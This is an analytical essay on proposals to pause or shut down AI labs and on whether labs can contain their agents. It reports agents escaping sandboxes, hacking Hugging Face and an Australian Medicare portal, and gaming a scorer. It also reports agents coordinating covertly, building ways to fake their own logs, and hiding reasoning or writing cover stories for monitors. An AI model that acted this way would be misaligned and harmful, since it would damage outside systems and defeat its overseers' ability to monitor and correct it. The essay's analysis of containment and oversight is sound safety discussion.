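Short of an exemption, regulators could publish guidance to help the labs work out which conversations the government would object to. Guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

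A law that set the pace would deal with the problem more cleanly, because a lab that obeys a statute doesn't need to agree on anything with its rivals. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the labs to slow down. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include speed limits on AI-driven AI development. The investor David Sacks had mocked him in August for wanting a "DMV for AI", and Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. California's DMV already regulates robotaxis, Huang's own example.

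## The case for stopping a lab now

Huang did not expect any lab to be in the situation he described. The day after the interview appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote that OpenAI already was. Others were also calling for a halt, mostly for different reasons. Their proposals would stop different things and set very different conditions for ending the halt. Some concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

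| Who proposes it | What would stop | For how long | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | OpenAI | Temporarily | OpenAI cleans up its act (he gives no test) |
| Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher | Algorithmic progress at the labs | No fixed term | The labs can keep thieves away from their models and research secrets |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar (the pause in their bill) | Work on the most advanced AI in the US | No fixed term | A new federal department has its staff and has set rules |
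| Sanders and Casar (the ban in their bill) | Superintelligence, and systems with traits that could lead to it | Permanently | Another act of Congress |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Large training runs and dangerous research, under an international agreement | Potentially decades | Developers can proceed without the catastrophic risks |

### Marcus turns the rule on OpenAI

Marcus published an essay called "Pause OpenAI, now" on 4 September, almost three weeks before Huang's remark. One trigger was a Reuters report of a second incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised a German website and the company told nobody for months.

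Marcus (2026), in *I think the answer is we have to shut the labs down*, summarized Huang's advice as "If a company can't control its software, we should shut it down." Australia's prime minister had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. Marcus concluded that "by Jensen's logic (and my own)" somebody should shut OpenAI down, at least for a while. He suggested receivership, in which a court appoints an outsider to run the company, and prosecution for the computer crimes a person would be charged with for doing the same thing.

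This misreads Huang. Marcus's one-line version omits the words "no way", and Huang had called for repairs, not closure, after the Hugging Face failure. Roach reported that Huang also called the frontier labs' fears a "distraction", so he was almost certainly not asking anyone to close OpenAI that week.

But Marcus's own case predates Huang's statement and rests on repeated break-ins and OpenAI's silence about them. OpenAI says it learned of the Australian intrusion in August and told Australia in September. The silence is a bigger problem for Huang's rule than the break-ins are, because the rule applies only if a lab admits that it can't contain its experiments. A company that takes weeks to tell a government about one escape seems unlikely to make that admission voluntarily.

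Marcus also listed questions for journalists to ask Huang, including whether the Australian incident was enough to require OpenAI to shut down and, if not, how bad things would have to get. These are fair questions, and Huang's rule doesn't answer them.

Marcus doesn't say, though, who would decide that OpenAI had improved enough to end the shutdown, or how. Receivership might help, because a receiver could keep ChatGPT running for customers while halting tests of unreleased agents, but he mentions it only in passing. Because his demand names a company, it does avoid a problem with an earlier proposal. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". He wondered at the time how anyone would know which systems those were, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's architecture or training data.

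### Christiano's pause for security

Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, argued that the labs should pause algorithmic progress (better methods of building models, not bigger computers) until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. He made the argument in *Paul Christiano*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published on 16 November. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board.

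Christiano sees roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. AI systems would do much of the work of improving AI, and at some point the labs would probably lose control of what they were producing. A lab that noticed this would want to stop. But if China could steal the weights or the methods, stopping would no longer keep the dangerous system out of use, and the lab would feel it had to carry on. So the labs need good security before they reach that point, or they won't be able to stop when they most need to. He also doubts that the labs assess risk well enough to notice when things are going wrong.

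He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. If a takeover this year requires superintelligence this year, his two figures imply that superintelligence would have about a 30% chance of taking over by the end of the year. Like Hinton's estimate, these are one expert's judgement. But the case for the pause would hold even if the numbers were much lower, because it requires only that the models are too dangerous to let anyone steal and that labs can't prevent the theft.

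Christiano's criticism of Huang's rule is better than Marcus's because it concerns timing. If Christiano is right, closing a lab once it admits it cannot contain its model might achieve little, because somebody else could already have the model.

His end condition is also easier to check than Marcus's, because outsiders can test a lab's security by trying to break in. They would still have to agree on how secure a lab must be. If labs had to keep out a state intelligence service, which is far harder than keeping out a criminal gang, the pause could last for years. Every leading lab would have to meet the standard, since a thief could target the least secure one.

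### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd, the day the Klein interview appeared. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' announcement cited the Hugging Face attack. Like Huang, Sanders argues from the labs' own words, but he uses them to justify a law, whereas Huang used them to embarrass the labs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products.

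The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, and people often confuse the two when arguing about it. The ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

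The pause covers work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023, so every frontier lab would have to stop. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department, would have to submit its plans before development, and would need approval before releasing a model to the public. Tying the end of the pause to staffing is risky because Congress could make the pause indefinite, without ever voting for that, by refusing to fund the department.

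Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, people who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors liken this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. This would shut a lab down whether or not it admitted anything.

The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress but reported support from inside the labs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". For the next Congress, Casar plans a narrower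 "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

### What an escape proves

A failure of containment does not show that containment is impossible, so Marcus is wrong to claim that Huang's logic requires closing OpenAI. But the temporary shutdown Marcus wants could still be justified. It requires only a finding that a lab's present procedures are bad enough to endanger other people, just as a health inspector can close a restaurant without finding that its kitchen could never be cleaned.

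A lab that can contain its agents in any single test may also still have escapes if it runs many tests. Suppose each test has a 99.9% chance of containing the agents, and the tests are independent. Over 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over 5,000 tests, it is more than 99%. OpenAI therefore can't answer Marcus by pointing to the tests that went well. It would have to show that its repairs have made escapes rare enough for the number of tests it runs, or mild enough for outsiders to tolerate.

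The reply barely addresses the other proposals. Christiano worries more about thieves breaking in than about agents escaping. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence even if no agent had yet escaped a sandbox, because they don't think people could control it.

### Who would take the lead

If a government closed one lab, its customers, investors and engineers would go to the others. This would do serious harm only if the others are less careful. Amodei's admission that milder incidents have happened across the industry suggests that labs may not differ much in how careful they are. But Marcus is aiming at the company with the worst known record, so whichever lab took the lead next would probably be no worse, and all the remaining labs would know that a break-in could get them shut down. This makes the objection to his plan fairly weak. A bigger danger is that labs would look less hard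 for escapes, since they can't report what they haven't found. His plan would need to punish concealment more heavily than the escapes themselves.

The objection is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar ban, and Marcus makes it himself. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, but called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He published this the day before he called for a pause at OpenAI. The two positions are consistent because the US would still have Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the frontier if OpenAI paused.

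Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address competition with China. The bill would require the government to seek agreements abroad, but the American pause would take effect without them. A short pause might do little harm if the American lead is as large as Amodei thinks, but a permanent ban would eventually eliminate any lead.

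Some campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence share the worry about acting alone. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a ban on new American data centres "unilateral disarmament" and argues that no plan can prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it. Ten months before Huang's interview, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, while people keep today's safe applications. The delay could last decades, according to the full report. If both countries kept to it, such an agreement would resolve the worry about the lead. But nothing would stop until both had signed and could check on each other, so the proposal offers little to anyone who thinks a lab is too dangerous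 to keep running now.

Christiano can reply that a rival may steal the model of a lab that races ahead with poor security, so spending some months on security could protect the lead. The objection still holds if the pausing labs are slow to finish that work, or if only the careful labs pause.

### AI that people already use

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs are developing today. The bill lists six precursor traits, and any system with even one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another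 listed trait. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

Outside evidence also bears on the first trait. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The trait of modifying one's own functions might even cover an agent that stores new skills as it works, which Huang described to Klein as routine.

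So this reply does apply. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true because the pause has a numerical threshold. But that offers little reassurance about the ban, which has no numerical threshold for the precursors it covers.

Reason goes too far, though, when it faults the bill for banning systems over what they could do rather than harm they have done. Any law meant to prevent a disaster has to work that way. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban must apply to dangerous precursors, because a court that waits for the outcome will be too late, and that the thresholds must be sharply defined, as in nuclear treaties. By that standard, Sanders and Casar were right to list precursors but defined them badly. The skinny bill would face the same drafting problem, since the current bill uses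 "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

Neither Marcus's proposal nor Christiano's has this defect. Marcus names a company, and a pause in algorithmic progress would leave existing products on sale.

As an alternative to the ban, Marcus recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter. Aguirre's wording would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build anything more capable only after showing "a capable independent authority", with high assurance, that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. This reverses the burden of proof in Huang's rule. It would also supply the end condition missing from Marcus's OpenAI shutdown. But nobody yet knows how to give high assurance about a frontier model's alignment, so Aguirre's condition could halt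 frontier development for a long time.

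## Whether the labs can contain their experiments

Huang would close a lab only if it had no way to contain its experiments. OpenAI's agents have escaped several times this year, so nobody disputes that containment has failed. It is less clear that failures are becoming more common as models improve, and even if they are, that would not prove containment impossible.

### The escapes in order

Before the public first heard of the problem through Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was running had hijacked a German wiki and run their own message board on it. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the activity to between 24 May and 22 June. The known harm is the hijacking itself. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters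 that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not address the claim about executives.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Australia that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and had written a small test file, but that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached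 patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. It wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Officials didn't tell the prime minister's office until nine days after the email, so OpenAI wasn't responsible for all of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agents might have compromised three other government systems.

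The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service on 12 May, and one of them reached the internet on 26 May. One team at OpenAI saw some of this activity at the time, but the people who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not know how much the activity mattered. They closed the holes they knew about and finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and agents reached the internet again that day.

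By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. They spread to dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Quartz (2026) adds that they got into four accounts on four services. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own network on the 19th, staff connected the two events on the 20th, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on the 21st. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general stress that Hugging Face had found the intrusion and gone to the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, by contrast, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused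 by one of its models* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the isolation of its training environment and questioned an outside chatbot. Nobody has reported any harm. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI had tightened its test security after the Hugging Face incident, but Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that the upgrades were insufficient.

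| Incident | From escape to discovery | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Unknown | Weeks, and only after Reuters reported it |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 42 days, including 29 before OpenAI told Australia |
| Hugging Face | 8 days after agents first ran code on its servers | 2 days |
| September escape | 15 minutes | Less than a week |

OpenAI now discovers incidents in minutes instead of weeks, probably because it extended its monitoring in August. This supports Huang's view that engineers can correct these faults. OpenAI's disclosure record is less reassuring, because until September it disclosed incidents quickly only when the victim had already gone public.

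### Why the July agents got out

Huang blamed the Hugging Face incident on poor isolation and poor instructions, and OpenAI's own inquiry largely supports this. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left off the protections it uses for its products. In a later test, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

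The test was badly designed for agents this persistent. Each of its 898 tasks required the agent to break into a piece of software, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up kept looking for other routes.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack on another company. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found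 the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

The previous section's formula for the chance of an escape assumed independent tests, but in these tests an agent that found a gap told the others. Such sharing makes separate escapes rarer than the formula predicts, but each one can involve hundreds of agents.

METR also found that the agents researched ways to alter or delete the records of their own work and built working methods of faking some entries. This is more troubling for Huang's side because monitoring depends on those records. Monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has conceded that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A monitor that would have caught the July agents may miss agents that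 are better at hiding what they do.

### What Transluce found in the logs

Most of what is known about escapes comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how they look. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used an independent source, the public records of a website that checks web addresses for security threats. It found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents trying to get around limits on their internet access.

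Cable and colleagues trace this activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the incidents that were already public, and found weaker evidence of it from November 2025. The latest scans date from 16 September. In May and June, the agents tried to hack three public data sources: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian health institute that the Medicare agent had tried. All three attempts seem to have failed, though the records are incomplete. Transluce dates the attempt on the institute to 20–21 June, just after the Medicare break-in, so agents may have tried it more than once.

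These agents were all looking up statistics, not taking security tests, and turned to hacking when the ordinary methods failed. A lab therefore can't solve the problem by putting only its security tests in a strong sandbox.

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported two more failed attempts, on the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed sites of the White House, several federal departments and five states. The researchers found no case in these records where an agent obtained information that wasn't already public.

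The logs don't show who ran the agents. Transluce links two of the three earlier hacking attempts to the group behind the German wiki, which OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but the source of the other activity is less certain. If the September scans were also OpenAI's, its agents were still getting around their limits a month after the company announced its first fixes.

### Other labs

OpenAI has published the most about its models' escapes and has the worst known record, and the two facts are probably connected. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

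Outside testers have had trouble too. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing them. The task required neither action. The letter also cites an incident at Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published anything comparable. That may be because it has had no serious escapes or because it hasn't looked as hard. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in nearly two months late, and only by going back through old runs, so a lab that hasn't done such a review can't say much about its own record.

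In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. That position is reasonable if someone outside Anthropic can check that the safeguards are holding.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI announced its first round of fixes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company put stronger sandboxes around any work that runs code written by a model, cut more of that work off from the internet, and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitors raise their most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the run. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which is enough that a lab under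 commercial pressure will be tempted to reduce it.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes further steps the company took after the September escape. OpenAI built an "offline world" for training and had its strongest models attack it. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real computer), found new paths to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate.

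On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's full containment scheme, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Each job runs in a sandbox, inside a virtual machine, inside a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models test these barriers continually, and the company monitors everything its frontier models produce. A job should stop automatically if a monitor finds that the model has reached the internet. A central system, the Control Room, can also halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. The output also stops if the Control Room breaks down.

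That last feature is a good fix for the problem in September, when the model kept running because the shutdown failed. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. In September the alert took up to 15 minutes and the human acknowledgement another three, so the new system would have eliminated most of the two and a half hours that followed, but little of those first 18 minutes. A delay of 18 minutes hardly matters when an agent is asking a chatbot questions, but it could matter a great deal when a large group of agents has already found a way into somebody else's network.

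OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies mostly on these barriers. They also apply at only one stage. Before release, OpenAI's staff use a new model for their own work outside the isolated environment, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring at that point. Huang spoke of "experiments", and it isn't clear whether he meant to include staff trying out an unreleased model on real work. If he did, even perfect sandboxes wouldn't meet his condition.

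### Whether containment is failing more often

The number of known escapes rose sharply between July and the end of September, but that number is a poor measure of how often escapes happen. Several of the incidents that became public in September had taken place in the spring. OpenAI, Reuters and Transluce were also looking harder for escapes. Suppose agents escape ten times a month throughout the year, and the lab notices 20% of the escapes in spring and 80% in autumn. The monthly count would rise from two to eight even though the escape rate stayed the same.

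Labs are also running more agents. OpenAI put 10,000 of them to work on a single mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, and its review of past activity covered billions of runs. The total number of escapes could rise even if the rate per run falls. Engineers need the rate to judge whether the repairs work, but people outside the lab care about the total.

Some evidence suggests that the agents became more inclined to break out. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems and the worst kinds of unauthorised communication both grew more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Transluce saw a similar progression in its logs, from simple lookups in November to evading access limits in March and attempted hacking in May, though it says this doesn't prove that the agents were learning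 over successive training runs.

So agents were probably trying harder to get out in the first half of the year. Whether they have succeeded more often since August depends on the repairs. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing its monthly escapes per million runs, with the same monitors applied to old and new records.

### The argument that containment is impossible

The best-known argument that nobody can contain a sufficiently advanced AI is mathematical, and it predates these incidents. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, built it on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The argument shows that a perfect test for harmful programs would do what Turing proved impossible:

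1. Suppose a procedure H can examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program P with input x. Write a new program Q that simulates P on x, which is harmless in itself, and then does something harmful if P finishes.
3. Q harms people if P finishes on x, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. So H's verdict on Q also reveals whether P finishes.
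5. H would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. So H can't exist.

A superintelligent system could in principle run any program. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee its containment, because a guarantee would require a procedure like H.

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can judge every program correctly, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs. A lab can also refuse to run any program it hasn't been able to clear, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that perfect virus detection is impossible for much the same reason, and companies continued to use computers.

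Step 2 also assumes that Q can do harm once P has finished. A sandbox is meant to remove that ability. A program on a computer with no outside connection can't attack Hugging Face, so nobody needs to predict what the program will do. The proof is about making such predictions, while containment in Huang's sense is about limiting what the program can reach.

Another common reply is that real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them. This is true but useless in practice, because even a machine with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, about 10^301, which is too many to check.

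In practice, a sandbox is itself software and may have flaws. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does exactly what its specification requires, assuming the hardware works as expected. Nobody has done that for a system as large as a frontier lab's training cluster. Such a cluster also needs openings, because researchers have to put tasks in and get results out. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that failed in July, but the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had connected so that models could install software.

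A model could also persuade a person to let it out, or write code that someone later runs outside the sandbox. No proof about the sandbox rules out either. So the case for pessimism rests on engineering problems and human error, which vary from lab to lab and which a lab can reduce. The mathematics adds very little to that case.

### What would show that Huang's condition is met

Counting escapes cannot prove that there is "no way" to contain the models, since a lab can always say that the next repair will work. A clean record also proves less than it seems to. If an outside team lets agents attack a sandbox n times and none gets out, the team can be 95% confident only that the chance of escape per attempt is below about 3/n, from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Three million failed attacks would put the chance below about one in a million. At that rate, a billion runs could still produce 1,000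 escapes, although the real number should be lower because most agents never try to get out.

Testing alone therefore can't show that a lab working on this scale can contain its experiments. Independent barriers help much more, because two that each fail once in a million runs would both fail in the same run only once in a trillion. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. But the July agents had linked several flaws, so an outsider should check that no single weakness can open both layers.

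A fair test of Huang's condition would start with the best containment a lab can practically build, including offline training, independent barriers and working monitors. If agents still reached outside computers, the lab would fix the fault and an outside team would attack the new version. The condition would begin to look true if, after several rounds, agents kept finding new ways out and there was no sign that escapes were becoming rarer or that the lab was catching them sooner. It would also be true in practice if the only secure setup were too restrictive for the lab to do its research. Huang added that the system would "damage the world", so to meet his condition, the escapes would also have to do serious harm before anyone could stop them.

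By this test, no lab is known to have met Huang's condition for shutting down. The September escape counts against OpenAI because it came after a round of repairs, but the model did no known damage, and the company then found stronger measures to take. Those measures are so new that a few weeks without an incident are only weak evidence that they work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, suggests a standard that would be easier to apply. It says that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.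 The lab would have to show that it can contain its next experiment, so nobody would have to prove that it could never contain one. An experiment without a convincing case would not go ahead, just as Huang's robotaxi would stay in the garage. A lab that couldn't make the case for any experiment worth running would meet Huang's condition for shutting down, even if it never admitted that it couldn't contain its models.

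## Whether a lab will stop by itself

Huang told Klein that the labs are "companies with agency". This summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training after their agents had got into other people's systems, and neither waited for the other to promise the same. So a chief executive can stop, but it is much less clear whether one would stop for long enough to fall behind, because these pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work.

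### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

Those two weeks were part of a more complicated stoppage. Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could restart. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. On the day of the announcement, the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Safety research was due to move to the tighter controls first.

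OpenAI presented all this as its own decision. Altman said the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI acted even though its closest rival had publicly said it would carry on, which is good evidence for Huang's view.

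But continuing would also have hurt OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. The company had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, pausing some training for two weeks may have been the better choice even for a company that cared only about winning.

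### Anthropic's quieter pause

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. For several weeks, it had stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house ones. It did so because its agents had taken unauthorised actions, which it had reported in July. By the time of the disclosure, most of the training had resumed under a new monitor built for those environments. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

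Anthropic was therefore probably pausing some training in the same weeks that it said its most capable models needed no pause. The two are compatible, because a lab can close some risky environments without stopping work on a model. However, nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the pause. An unannounced pause may make a lab's experiments safer, but it can't reassure a rival that is deciding whether to slow down.

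Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, made much the same complaint to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had apparently announced none by early September.

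### The September pause and the Klein interview

OpenAI's second pause followed the escape of 20 September, in which an agent got out through a gap in the filter on website names. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to the incident report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work on less capable models could continue.

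OpenAI says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider halt may have been shorter. According to an Associated Press story, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI decided on it a few hours after disclosing other incidents on Friday 25 September. If so, the pause on everything other than the faulty run lasted about six days.

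News of the pause came out on 25 September, two days after Huang's interview appeared, so his remark was not a comment on it, and Klein's readers could not have taken it into account when judging the remark. The August pause had been public for five weeks by then, and it was the best example Huang could have used.

Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others. It set these conditions itself and judged when it had met them. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had also disconnected frontier training from the internet by 23 October.

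### What competitors released

Gizmodo accused the labs of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and deploy new models. Anthropic didn't delay its products for OpenAI's sake. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about Anthropic's new Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, six days after OpenAI restarted.

That release is weak evidence that Anthropic gained from the pause, though. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and a lab needs months to develop and test a model, so Anthropic must have done nearly all the work before 20 September. OpenAI was also releasing products again soon afterwards. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, on 5 November. If the pause did set OpenAI back, the effect would show up in models that the labs were still training then, and an 11-day delay would be hard to distinguish from all the other reasons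 one model comes out later than another.

### Keeping a model inside the company

By November, some of the labs' staff were asking for a longer stop. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

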